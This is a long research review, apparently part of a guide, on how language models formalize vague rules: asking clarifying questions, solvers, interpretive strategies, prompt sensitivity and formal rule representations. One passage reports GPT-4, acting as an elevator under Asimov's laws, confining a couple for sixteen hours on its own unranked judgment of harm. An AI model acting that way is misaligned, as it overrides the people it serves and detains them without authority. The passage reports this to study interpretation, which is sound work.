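*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models ask about unclear sentences when told to. In the study, models turn descriptions of office procedures into formal rules about which steps must, may or cannot follow others. The researchers wrote twelve deliberately unclear sentences about loan applications, farm subsidies and claims at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, and told seven models to ask a question whenever a sentence was ambiguous or lacked detail.

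OpenAI's o3 did best. For nearly every sentence, it either asked a relevant question or returned no rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro came next and occasionally asked a suitable question. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner did noticeably worse. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 nano did worst, consistently producing rules without asking anything.

Returning nothing is a good response to only some of the twelve sentences. Four were hedged remarks, such as one that further actions "may not be expected" in some cases after a rejection. These forbid nothing, so an empty list of rules is reasonable. Three were clear in English but did not fit the formal language or the list of steps. For example, one limited validation to two times, but the language could express only "at most once". The other five left out something essential. One allowed "receiving an objection" at most once, but the UWV procedure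 has two kinds of objection, and the limit could apply to each kind or to both together. A model that returns nothing for this sentence drops a real limit, and the user may never notice.

Norouzifar and colleagues then tried o3 on a real description, a UWV expert's one-paragraph explanation of the claims procedure. The model generated six questions. One was whether a claim blocked for missing information must always be unblocked, or whether the case could end while it was still blocked. The expert said it could end that way. Another question revealed that the description mentioned a step that did not exist.

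These questions still missed some requirements. The expert thought of two of them only after seeing a diagram of the resulting process, which broke them. The first kind of block must never apply to a rejected claim, and a client must not repay the money twice. An algorithm had drawn the diagram from both the rules and the agency's records, so the rules alone did not determine what the process allowed.

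### From several formulas to one question

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, built a system that asks questions about engineering requirements and then translates the requirements into signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. In one example, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, another signal, x₂, must decrease for the next 30 seconds.

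The system first checks for missing details. Fang and colleagues call a requirement vague if it lacks a time, number or condition that the formula needs, even if none of its words has borderline cases. A model trained to recognise such gaps detects that the example gives no value for the decrease. A second model generates a direct question about the value, and the user answers 0.5.

The system then looks for ambiguity. If another trained model reports one, the system goes through five steps:

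1. A model formalizes the requirement several times, with some random variation, to produce a set of candidate formulas.
2. It translates each candidate back into plain English, with fixed wording for each symbol so that differences in style don't look like differences in meaning.
3. It compares these descriptions with one another and with the original requirement, and lists the differences in a discrepancy report.
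4. It writes a question for the user about the differences in the report and nothing else.
5. It rewrites the requirement to include the user's answer and checks again for ambiguity.

In the example, the question is when "the next 30 seconds" begins. The user answers that the period starts the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2, and the system produces this formula:

F[10,150]( x₁ > 0.2 ) → G[0,30]( x₂ < 0.5 )

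F[10,150] means "at some time from second 10 to second 150", and G[0,30] means "throughout seconds 0 to 30". The formula does not match the user's answers. Its 30 seconds begin at second 0, so if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula checks x₂ more than a minute too early. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, which is not the same as decreasing by 0.5. The question about the value left unclear whether the signal should fall by 0.5 or to 0.5.

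This may only be a slip in the paper's illustration, but it shows why the last of Zhang and Choi's tasks needs its own check. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters got 40.0% of factual questions right without clarification and 50.9% with a clarifying question and its answer. But on ambiguous translations, the same kind of help lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 40.9%. After receiving an answer, a drafter should run the new formula on a case the answer was meant to settle.

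### Results on engineering requirements

Fang and colleagues used 2,000 test requirements from two artificial datasets. A program generated the first, DeepSTL, from templates. Language models wrote most of the second, STL-DivEn, starting from 120 handmade examples, and people checked the results. To train the models that detect problems, Fang and colleagues produced another 9,200 labelled examples by having GPT-4o spoil clear requirements, for example by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high".

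ClarifySTL was compared with 16 other methods. Eleven translated the requirements directly, and five used general-purpose models that could ask questions. The table shows some of the results. "Formula accuracy" is the share of symbols that match the reference formula in the same position. "Same verdict" is the share of test signals on which the generated formula and the reference formula agree, which matters more to anyone using the formula.

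| Method | DeepSTL: formula accuracy | DeepSTL: same verdict | STL-DivEn: formula accuracy | STL-DivEn: same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifySTL | 67.1% | 82.7% | 70.7% | 84.9% |
| KGST (trained for this task, no questions) | 52.8% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 73.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no questions | 40.1% | 58.4% | 55.4% | 71.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with questions | 45.7% | 63.2% | 54.7% | 69.5% |

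KGST is the fairest comparison for ClarifySTL because both write formulas with a model trained on DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. ClarifySTL's formula accuracy was 14.3 percentage points higher than KGST's on DeepSTL and 13.5 points higher on STL-DivEn, though the paper's abstract gives slightly smaller gains.

All five general-purpose models that Fang and colleagues tested did better on DeepSTL when they could ask questions, but worse on STL-DivEn. The paper concludes that methods that ask questions do better than those that don't, but its results support this for only one dataset. Asking a question can evidently make the results worse if it is about the wrong thing or if the model misuses the answer.

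Three people experienced in the logic judged whether each of GPT-4o's questions identified the real ambiguity. With an ordinary prompt, 45.6% did. The figure rose to 67.1% when the model compared candidate formulas directly, and to 94.6% when it compared their English translations. About three candidates were enough. Adding more brought little improvement and eventually made the questions worse.

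The evidence is weaker on whether a question recovers what the owner meant. Ten researchers and graduate students with at least three years' experience of the logic answered the questions, but they did not own the requirements. Different people's answers to the same question led to matching formulas 87.2% of the time. Such high agreement is surprising if the requirement left out the information, so the participants may have had other clues to the intended answer. A rule owner who has never thought about emotional harm will have no such clues.

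### What back-translation shows about "promptly"

ClarifySTL would probably treat "promptly" as a missing detail and ask for a number. Its comparison of English translations can nevertheless be useful for the running example. Suppose a model formalizes the duty to notify three times and translates the formulas back:

- The provider must notify a harmed user within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
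- The provider must notify a harmed user within 72 hours of discovering the incident.
- The provider must notify a harmed user within 72 hours of the start of the incident.

The differences show that the owner has to decide both the length of the period and when it starts. Even if all three versions contained "within 72 hours of discovering the incident", comparing them with the policy would show that the policy sets no such limit. The roundtrip check described earlier would miss this mismatch.

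If every candidate contains the open predicate PromptNotice(i,u), each translation will be "The provider must promptly notify a harmed user". This matches the policy almost word for word, so the discrepancy report will be empty and nobody will ask who decides whether a notice was prompt.

The same happens if a separate definition contains the 72-hour limit and the model translates only the main formula, so a reviewer should have the definitions translated too.

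### Finding the assumptions worth asking about

Lawyers cannot list every background assumption behind a contract before anyone formalizes it. Wang and colleagues propose having a solver use minimal correction subsets to find the few assumptions that affect a particular conclusion, then asking a lawyer only about those.

If a set of statements cannot all be true together, a correction subset is a group of them whose removal makes the rest consistent. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) defines a correction subset as minimal if putting back any one of the removed statements would make the rest inconsistent again.

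The 54-hour notice to a user with emotional harm provides a small example. Hold the policy and the facts fixed, along with the claim that the provider is not in breach. Then add three assumptions:

- A1: Emotional harm counts as harm.
- A2: A notice sent more than 24 hours after discovery is not prompt.
- A3: A notice sent after the end of the next calendar day is not prompt.

Together they contradict the claim that there was no breach. Removing A1 resolves the contradiction, because the duty to notify no longer arises. Removing only A2 or only A3 does not, because the notice is still late under the other. The minimal correction subsets are therefore {A1} and {A2, A3}. A lawyer who believes the provider complied can see that she must give up either A1 or both time limits.

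Wang and colleagues describe their sets slightly differently, as assumptions that would make a conclusion follow if accepted, when the text alone does not settle it. In the example, the smallest sets that make a breach follow are {A1, A2} and {A1, A3}. Together with the fixed statements, each is a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) defines as an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if it loses any member. This second list helps the drafter order the questions. A1 is in both sets, so the drafter should first ask whether emotional harm counts. If the lawyer says no, neither time limit matters in this case.

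Wang and colleagues present this proposal as future work and have not yet tried it with lawyers. A solver can choose only among assumptions that somebody has written down. If nobody has considered that the clock might start when the incident begins, no subset will include that possibility.

### Asking for a definition or a verdict

"What does 'promptly' mean?" is a definitional question. A good answer would cover every future case, but the owner may reply "without undue delay", which is no easier to formalize, or name a number without thinking about the cases it will be used to decide. The UWV expert gave a vague answer by calling a sequence of steps "generally correct", which left open what else could happen.

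The rule owner can answer a case question, such as "Is a notice after 54 hours a breach?", without writing a definition. Comparing drafts produces edge-case stories that can serve as examples. But each case has to isolate one issue. If the user has suffered only emotional harm and the owner says there was no breach, the owner may think that 54 hours is prompt or that emotional harm doesn't count. If the user instead has an undisputed loss of $5,000, only the timing is in doubt.

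A few questions about specific cases can quickly narrow down a number. Suppose the candidate limits are 24, 48, 72 and 168 hours. If the owner says that notice after 54 hours is not a breach, that rules out 24 and 48. Asking about notice after 100 hours will then distinguish between 72 and 168.

This works only if the owner has a fixed limit in mind. If she accepted 54 hours because the provider was small and the incident complicated, her answer does not support a 72-hour limit for everyone. The drafter should therefore also ask for her reason. A sensible order is to start with two or three cases, ask her to state a general rule, and then show her how that rule applies to a case she has not seen. None of the experiments above compared this order with asking for a definition first, but the UWV expert's late corrections suggest that people recognise some mistakes only when they see the consequences.

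People often check their understanding by showing a result and asking whether it is right. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied conversations in which one person described a structure and another built it from virtual blocks. When an "it" or "that" was ambiguous, the builders usually built something and asked "like this?" They hardly ever asked what the word referred to. Virtual blocks are easy to move, so a wrong guess was easy to undo. Drafters can do the same with a trial run of a formal rule, but not once the rule is being used to decide real cases.

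The language models in that study asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, but asked less often about uncertainty over the task. If they behave the same way with rules, a model might ask whether "it" in "limit it" means the harm or the incident, but not whether emotional harm counts. A drafter should therefore not rely on the model's questions to show which choices matter most.

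### Asking too much, or asking the wrong person

A leading question can make a model's guess look like the owner's decision. "Shall we use the usual 72 hours?" encourages the owner to agree and implies that 72 hours is the usual limit. "Does 'promptly' mean 24 hours or 72?" sounds more neutral, but it leaves out every other number and the option of a flexible standard.

A question can also restrict the answers to what the formal language can express. The UWV expert had written that a client receives between one and three payments. Because the formal language could not express a limit of three, o3 asked whether to require at least one payment or exactly one. The expert accepted "at least one", so the rules lost the upper limit. o3 explained the restriction, but a busy owner could easily agree without noticing that the limit would be lost. It would be clearer to ask, "The formal rule would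 allow a tenth payment. Is that acceptable?"

Even good questions become a burden if there are too many. ClarifySTL averaged 3.7 rounds per requirement. When Fang and colleagues replaced one of its specialised question-writers with an ordinary prompt, the average rose to at least 6, and the formulas became less accurate. At 3.7 rounds each, fifty unclear sentences would take 185 rounds, and long before the end the owner may start approving suggestions without reading them. The drafter can ask once about a word that appears in several clauses, after checking that it means the same thing in each, and can drop questions that would not change a verdict. If the owner has time for only ten questions, the drafter should choose the ten with the largest expected savings.

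The person who answers may not be entitled to decide. A model usually asks whoever is using it, often a programmer who wants to finish the draft. In the earlier calculation, asking reduced the expected loss by 20 because the answer was certain to be right. If a programmer who guesses at the owner's wishes is wrong 20% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, the same as from not asking. Asking may be worse in practice, because the programmer's guess will look like an instruction. The question should allow the answer "I can't decide this", in which case the drafter should take it to the rule owner.

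Finally, the owner may want a term to stay open. ClarifySTL barely allows this, since it keeps asking questions until it finds no missing details, and it asks the user to try again if an answer doesn't supply what it needs. An engineer specifying a brake probably has to give a number, but the owner of a policy that requires "reasonable steps" may rightly refuse to list them. For such a term, the drafter should first ask whether the formal rule should define it at all. If not, the drafter needs to ask who will judge each case and what the program should do until that person has decided.

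## Limiting the model's choice by rewriting the rule or prescribing how to interpret it

A model sometimes has to formalize a vague rule when nobody is available to explain what it means. The company that wrote the policy may have closed, or the model may be converting hundreds of clauses overnight while everyone who could answer is asleep.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model choosing an interpretation on its own. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for at least sixteen hours. Its answer treated imprisonment as a possible harm too, but a lesser one than infection,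 although the law doesn't rank the two.

People can limit such choices beforehand by rewriting the rule so that it leaves less to decide, or by telling the model how to interpret it. He and colleagues tested both methods on 56 principles adapted from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Other models acted as interpreters, reading real chatbot conversations from a collection called WildChat and judging whether each response complied with a principle. The main test set contained 5,000 conversations.

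### Measuring disagreement in bits

He and colleagues measure disagreement between interpreters by entropy, the quantity that Zhang and Choi used to choose questions. If a share p of the interpreters say that a response complies and the rest say that it does not, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When ten interpreters split five to five, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit. When they split nine to one, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. He and colleagues calculate the entropy for every conversation and average the results.

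Low entropy in the interpreters' votes, like agreement between drafts, shows consistency but doesn't prove correctness. Nine votes for "complies" and one against give the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as one vote for and nine against. High entropy doesn't prove that a rule is unclear either, since half the interpreters may have misread a clear word.

### Prescribing an interpretive strategy

He and colleagues tested interpretive instructions on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Five models cannot split evenly, so entropy is at most 0.97 bits, when they split three to two. Without instructions, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 principles.

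He and colleagues then took the five principles with the highest entropy and repeated the test, instructing the model to use each of twelve strategies adapted from *Reading Law*, a handbook by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. The "narrow" strategy is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" strategy is to serve the purpose, even if that means departing from the text. The other ten are more specific. For example, "negative implication" means treating a list as complete, "surplus meaning" means giving every word some effect, and "harmonization" means making the parts of a rule compatible.

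| Principle (shortened) | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) |
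| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of principle and strategy, but considerable disagreement remained, and no strategy was best for every principle. The broad strategy tied for the lowest entropy on the principle about assumptions but slightly increased disagreement on the one about human control.

It is less certain that the strategies themselves caused the improvement. Only the prompts with a strategy explained that rules can be ambiguous and that judges use tools to interpret them. One result suggests that this explanation mattered. The "consistent usage" strategy, which tells the model to give a repeated word the same meaning throughout, lowered the entropy of the principle about flexibility and human control from 0.64 to 0.50, even though that principle is one short sentence with no repeated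 term. A fair comparison would include an instruction of similar length with no interpretive content.

A strategy can also make models disagree where they had agreed. He and colleagues compared the average fall in entropy where the models had disagreed with the average rise where they had agreed. For the principle about humanity's benefit, the rise was larger under every strategy except "surplus meaning". Overall entropy still fell because the models had agreed in so few conversations.

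Allowing fewer strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues suggest that, in theory, it can only reduce entropy or leave it unchanged. If nine interpreters say yes and one says no, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If an instruction then excludes eight of the nine who say yes, the remaining two interpreters are evenly split and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

A drafter who prescribes no strategy will still get a tendency toward the narrow or broad reading, without knowing which. Where the two strategies produced opposite verdicts, all five models, when given no strategy, matched the broad verdict more often than the narrow one on average. The pattern reversed for some principles, including one about avoiding racism, sexism and other forms of harm.

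### Rewriting the rule

In the second experiment, a small model rewrote five principles to reduce disagreement. This time, He and colleagues used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, to judge the conversations under each of the twelve strategies, and counted the results as twelve interpreters.

He and colleagues tried two methods of rewriting. In the first, the small model received some disputed conversations and generated ten new wordings, and the program kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. In the second, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. Agreement between the interpreters counted for 80% of the score, and character-by-character similarity to the original wording counted for the other 20%. The table shows the rewrites they selected because the entropy was low and most human annotators thought the meaning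 was preserved.

| Original requirement (shortened) | Rewritten requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
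| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first rewrite changes the norm from O(oppose) to O(¬promote), in the notation of the running example. A pancake recipe does not promote, condone or oppose torture, so it complies with the new version but breaks the old one on a literal reading. This probably explains much of the new agreement, since most conversations have nothing to do with torture and so clearly comply with the new version. The author may have wanted this change, but the experiment couldn't show whether that was so. Seven annotators scored whether the rewrite had substantially changed the meaning, and their average score implies that only one or two thought it had.

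The first method turned the principle about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response follows that rule, because hardly any ordinary response contains a song. The annotators gave the rewrite an average of −0.86, on a scale where −1 means the meaning has changed significantly. A majority accepted only one of this method's five rewrites, but all five from a version of the second method that trained on all the principles together.

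Rewarding rewrites that stay close to the original wording helps, but it is a weak safeguard for a rule's meaning, because inserting "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse it.

The results also depend on which models interpret the rule. When five different models judged the principle about torture, at least one disagreed with the others in only 24% of conversations, among the lowest figures for any principle. For the principle about equality, that share was 94%, yet changing the interpretive strategy hardly affected Qwen's verdicts, and the entropy between them never exceeded 0.029. A rule can therefore look clear when one model applies twelve strategies to it and still divide five models. He et al. scored the rewrites with the same model that had guided the rewriting, and they leave tests with several judges to future work.

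In the running example, replacing "promptly" with "within 72 hours" would remove nearly all disagreement about a notice sent after 54 hours. "Within 24 hours" or "within ten minutes" would work equally well, so low entropy is no reason to prefer one deadline over another.

### From judging responses to writing formulas

He and colleagues tested how models apply rules, not how they translate them into logic. Their interpreters judged one conversation at a time and could read the same principle differently in the next. A finished formalization gives the same verdict whenever the facts are the same, so its entropy over repeated runs is 0, even if its author interpreted the rule badly. The size of the improvements in the study therefore doesn't predict how much a similar instruction would help a model that writes formulas.

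The measure is still useful as a quick way to rank cases when there are too many drafts to compare in pairs. Suppose a reviewer runs ten drafts of the notification rule on the same hundred incidents. An incident on which the drafts split five to five deserves attention before one on which they split nine to one.

Several of the strategies would also address particular kinds of silent resolution if included in a formalization prompt, but no one has tested them for this use.

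| Strategy | What it would require in the running example |
|---|---|
| Omitted case: add nothing that the text does not state or reasonably imply | No 72-hour limit unless a permitted source contains one |
| Surplus meaning: give every word some effect | Something in the formula for "reasonable" |
| General terms: do not narrow a general word | No definition of "harm" that covers only physical and financial harm |

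Strategies can conflict. If the policy instead required notice of "harm, including financial loss and physical injury", emotional harm would still count under "general terms", but "negative implication" would treat the list as complete and exclude it. A prompt that contains both strategies needs to state which one takes priority, or the model will choose between them.

### Verdicts that change with the wording of the question

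Prescribing a strategy helps little if rewording the request changes the result anyway. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a driver's policy covers accessories in his car, and an accident damages his GPS unit. The question is whether the unit is an "accessory" as ordinary speakers of English understand the word.

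Purushothama and colleagues asked about each scenario in nine ways. One version asked whether the driver was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered, or was not covered, or had it choose between options A and B. The models gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in fewer than 1% of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Without the four most troublesome wordings, three of which involved disagreement or negation, the figure rose to only about 33%. The researchers warn that someone who wants a particular verdict could keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

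The 1% figure probably exaggerates how unstable a current model would be. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other was GPT-4. Half of the open-weight models had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and the study took each verdict from the first word or symbol of the response. People might also have trouble with a question such as whether they disagree that someone is not covered, but the human participants in the comparison data never saw the nine versions.

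Those data came from an earlier survey, with about 30 human judgments per scenario. GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question matched the human judgments best. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in them (R² = 0.60) and predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% is a generous estimate because Purushothama and colleagues used the human judgments to set the cut-off between the two verdicts.

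A student note, *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether legal texts from eight cases in a US federal appeals court were ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court half the time. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no reason to let a model decide alone that a term is clear enough to need no interpretation.

### Consistent answers and legitimate ones

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that interpretation by language models faces two separate gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can change the outcome. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly repeatable result may measure the wrong thing. It compares the second problem to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal about how hot the surface of the sun is. A huge, carefully run survey would give stable results, but it would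 measure people's opinions rather than the sun's temperature.

Low entropy can help close only the reliability gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues also point out that some of the best attempts to close one gap cause the biggest problems with the other. The requirement to include a song is an extreme example, since it would make verdicts more consistent by making them irrelevant to the original principle.

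They accept that models are good at writing computer code, because people value code for what it does. A formal rule is hard to classify this way, because code can apply a 72-hour limit perfectly and still contain an interpretation that nobody had the authority to make.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, assume for the sake of argument that a model could closely match what ordinary people think a legal text means, and that every judge uses the same model and prompt. Verdicts might then become more consistent, but the value judgments would only move to the training data, the developers' design decisions and the prompt. For instance, somebody must still decide which context the model should consider.

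Telling an interpreter to use the ordinary meaning does not settle that question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case, justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 statute disagreed about whether its ban on sex discrimination protected gay and transgender employees. Pruss and Allen attribute the disagreement partly to different views of the relevant context, such as what most Americans thought about homosexuality in 1964. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that asking for "the" ordinary meaning also assumes there is a single correct answer.

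The strongest defense of these methods is that critics should compare models with the tools judges already use. Judges can choose whichever dictionary supports their view, and an intuition leaves no record that others can check. Judge Newsom, who consulted ChatGPT about the trampoline, thinks models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documents the research. He recommends models as one tool among several and insists that no judge should apply their output mechanically.

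Some evidence supports this more modest use. Pruss and Allen report that the legal scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked ChatGPT to estimate how many people would call a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects "vehicles". The estimates came reasonably close to the results of a survey of about 2,800 English speakers. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams tried several prompts and chose one that reproduced results they already had. Testing that prompt on new words, with new surveys, would show how serious the objection is.

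The defenders seem right about using a model to suggest readings, especially when the alternative is one programmer's guess. Their reply gives less support to letting a model choose the reading that goes into a formula, because Newsom's proposal depends on a person weighing the model's answer against other evidence.

### What a formalization prompt should prescribe

No study described here has tested a complete set of interpretive instructions for turning rules into logic. The following prompt is a recommendation drawn from the evidence above, written for the running example:

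> Use only the policy, its definitions and the attached rulings. If a term is defined, use that definition. Otherwise, use its ordinary meaning in context. Give every word some effect, and add no number, list or exception that these sources do not support. If more than one reading remains, prefer the one that best serves a purpose stated in the policy. If there is still doubt, leave the term undefined and mark it for a person to decide. Until then, treat possible harm as harm when deciding whether to send a notice. List every term that allowed another reading, the alternatives, and the instruction you used to choose between them.

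The list of permitted sources stops the model from borrowing a deadline from a law that does not apply. It should name particular documents and versions, because an instruction to use "relevant law" would leave the model to decide what is relevant. If the list is too narrow, the model will lack definitions that a lawyer would look up.

The prompt puts the text before the purpose because a model that has to guess the purpose has another choice to make. This order is a policy decision, and the experiments don't show that it is the best one. The owner of a policy meant to protect vulnerable users might reasonably put purpose first. An owner who doesn't have time to answer questions about four hundred clauses may still have time to approve one prompt that applies to all of them.

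The default for doubtful cases should depend on what the program will do with the verdict, rather than being the same for every use of the word "harm". If the program sends notices, treating possible harm as harm results in an unnecessary message when there was none. If it fines providers, the same default would punish them for conduct that may not have broken the rule, so the program should impose no fine until someone has decided whether there was harm.

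The required output needs to list doubtful terms separately from the formula, and even then the list will probably be incomplete. The section "Recording interpretive assumptions beside the formal rule" covers what to keep.

A reviewer can find some of the omissions by running the prompt twice more, once with the request reworded and once with purpose placed before text, and comparing the verdicts.

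## Writing a formal rule that keeps a term open

A prompt can include an instruction to leave a doubtful term undefined, but the finished program still has to do something when it reaches that term. The simplest solution is for the program to ask a person. It can also store several readings of the term and compare the results.

### A question for each case

"Reasonable steps" suits an open predicate. The formal rule contains ReasonableSteps(i,u) without defining it, and a named reviewer supplies its value for each incident i and user u. The reviewer needs three possible answers: yes, no and "not yet decided". If the program treated a missing value as false, it would find the provider in breach before the reviewer had judged the steps. With the third value, the program can report that it has no verdict because the reviewer has not decided.

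The items in the brackets also matter. With ReasonableSteps(i), the reviewer would have to give one answer for everyone affected by the incident. A password reset may be enough for most of them but useless to a woman whose private photographs leaked.

An open predicate leaves the hard question to a reviewer, who may answer it carelessly. A reviewer who can close each of forty cases by pressing "yes" will soon do so without much thought. The program can require a written reason, but she can paste the same sentence forty times. Sending one case in twenty to a second reviewer who can't see the first answer would probably be more useful. Frequent disagreement would show that the reviewers need guidance or more time, though this check can't reveal mistakes that both make.

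### A number with a name

The model's draft of the running example buried "72 hours" inside the definition of PromptNotice. A builder can give the number a name instead:

notice_limit = 72 hours

PromptNotice(i,u) ↔ noticeTime(i,u) − discoveryTime(i) ≤ notice_limit

The verdicts stay the same, but the rule owner can now find the number and change it in one place. A reviewer can require that digits appear only in the list of parameters, and can check this with a simple text search.

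A parameter also lets the program work out which limits would change a verdict. If a user suffered harm that counts and received notice after 54 hours, the provider is in breach under any limit shorter than 54 hours and has complied under any other. If the owner will say only that the limit is between 24 and 72 hours, the program needs to test just those two values, because a longer limit can turn a breach into compliance but never the reverse. It can accept notices sent within 24 hours, reject those sent after more than 72, and refer the rest to a person.

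This works for "promptly" because time can be measured on a scale. A line such as `reasonableness_threshold = 0.7` would work only if someone had already scored the reasonableness of the provider's steps between 0 and 1, and assigning that score would be the hard part. Even for "promptly", a single limit doesn't vary with the size of the provider or the complexity of the incident.

### A separate rule for what counts

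"Harm" needs a list of kinds instead of a number. The builder can write each kind as an interpretive rule, like Janeček and Sartor's rule that a bicycle is a vehicle:

Harm(i,u) ← Physical(i,u)

Harm(i,u) ← Financial(i,u)

Harm(i,u) ← Emotional(i,u)

The arrow ← means "if". An owner who decides that emotional harm does not count can delete the last line without changing the duty to notify. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), which defines a standard format for exchanging legal rules between programs, likewise separates constitutive statements, which define concepts, from prescriptive statements, which oblige, permit or forbid something.

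Separate rules can also be labeled by source. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code and marked every rule that came from an earlier judgment rather than the code. Earlier judgments are only suggestions in Italy, so a user needs to know when a result depends on one.

An interpretive rule affects every clause that uses the word it interprets. If another clause lets the provider suspend anyone who harms a fellow user, adding emotional harm to the definition widens that power too. The builder should check each clause and use a second predicate where the word has a different meaning.

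The list also fails when an incident causes a kind of harm the builder didn't foresee. Suppose an incident reveals a user's address to a violent former partner, who has not yet gone there. The user is in danger but doesn't know it, and has suffered no injury, loss or distress. None of the three lines applies, so a program that treats unsupported conclusions as false will find no harm. The builder can add Harm(i,u) ← OtherHarm(i,u), where OtherHarm is an open predicate. A person then has to examine every incident that fits none of the listed kinds, which could be most of them.

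In Catala, a programming language for statutes, a value can have a default and a set of exceptions. For example, the notice limit might be 72 hours by default, 24 hours if bank details leaked, and a week if the police ask for a delay. If bank details leaked and the police ask for a delay, two exceptions apply, and the program returns a conflict error instead of applying either one. If no exception applies and the condition for the default is false, it returns an "empty" error. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that needs judgment and an empty result as a gap in the law. These errors are useful warnings, but a conflict may also mean that the translator forgot to specify which exception takes priority.

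### Several readings side by side

When the owner has not yet chosen a reading, the formal text can store all the candidates. LegalRuleML has an element called Alternatives for this purpose. Adapted to the running example, it looks like this:

```
<lrml:Alternatives key="promptly">
  <lrml:fromLegalSources keyref="#policy"/>
  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#within24hours"/>
  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#within72hours"/>
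  <lrml:hasAlternative keyref="#asSoonAsPracticable"/>
</lrml:Alternatives>
```

The second line links the readings to the policy, and the next three point to rules stored elsewhere in the file. Another element, Context, can set which reading applies in which circumstances. For example, a provider could use the 24-hour rule for customers in one country and the 72-hour rule for those in another.

OASIS defines Alternatives as a mutually exclusive collection. Physical and emotional harm can both count as harm, so they are not alternatives in this sense. The builder instead has to store two whole definitions of "harm", one that includes emotional harm and one that excludes it.

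The standard can record different interpretations but is not meant to explain how they arise. It is also not tied to any particular logic, so the program that reads the file needs its own method of reaching a verdict.

### A verdict over all the readings

One method is to compute the verdict under every admissible combination of readings. If all the combinations give the same verdict, the case is settled, even though nobody has chosen among them. Philosophers of vagueness use a similar test called supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

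If the verdicts differ, the program can identify which terms cause the difference. It changes the reading of one term while holding the others fixed, and reports the term if the verdict ever changes.

The six-way table in the first section had one undecided cell because nobody knew whether the provider could have sent the notice sooner. If it could have notified the user on the first day, a notice after 54 hours was not sent as soon as practicable, and every combination gives a verdict. The table below shows the results for that case and two others, on the same assumption.

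| User's harm | Notice sent after | Combinations that give a breach | Program's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $5,000 | 90 hours | 6 of 6 | Breach |
| Lost $5,000 | 54 hours | 4 of 6 | Depends on "promptly" |
| Emotional harm only | 54 hours | 2 of 6 | Depends on "harm" and "promptly" |

The company can decide the first case without consulting anyone. In the last case, one answer from the owner may be enough. If she says that emotional harm does not count, or that the limit is 72 hours, there is no breach, whatever she thinks about the other term.

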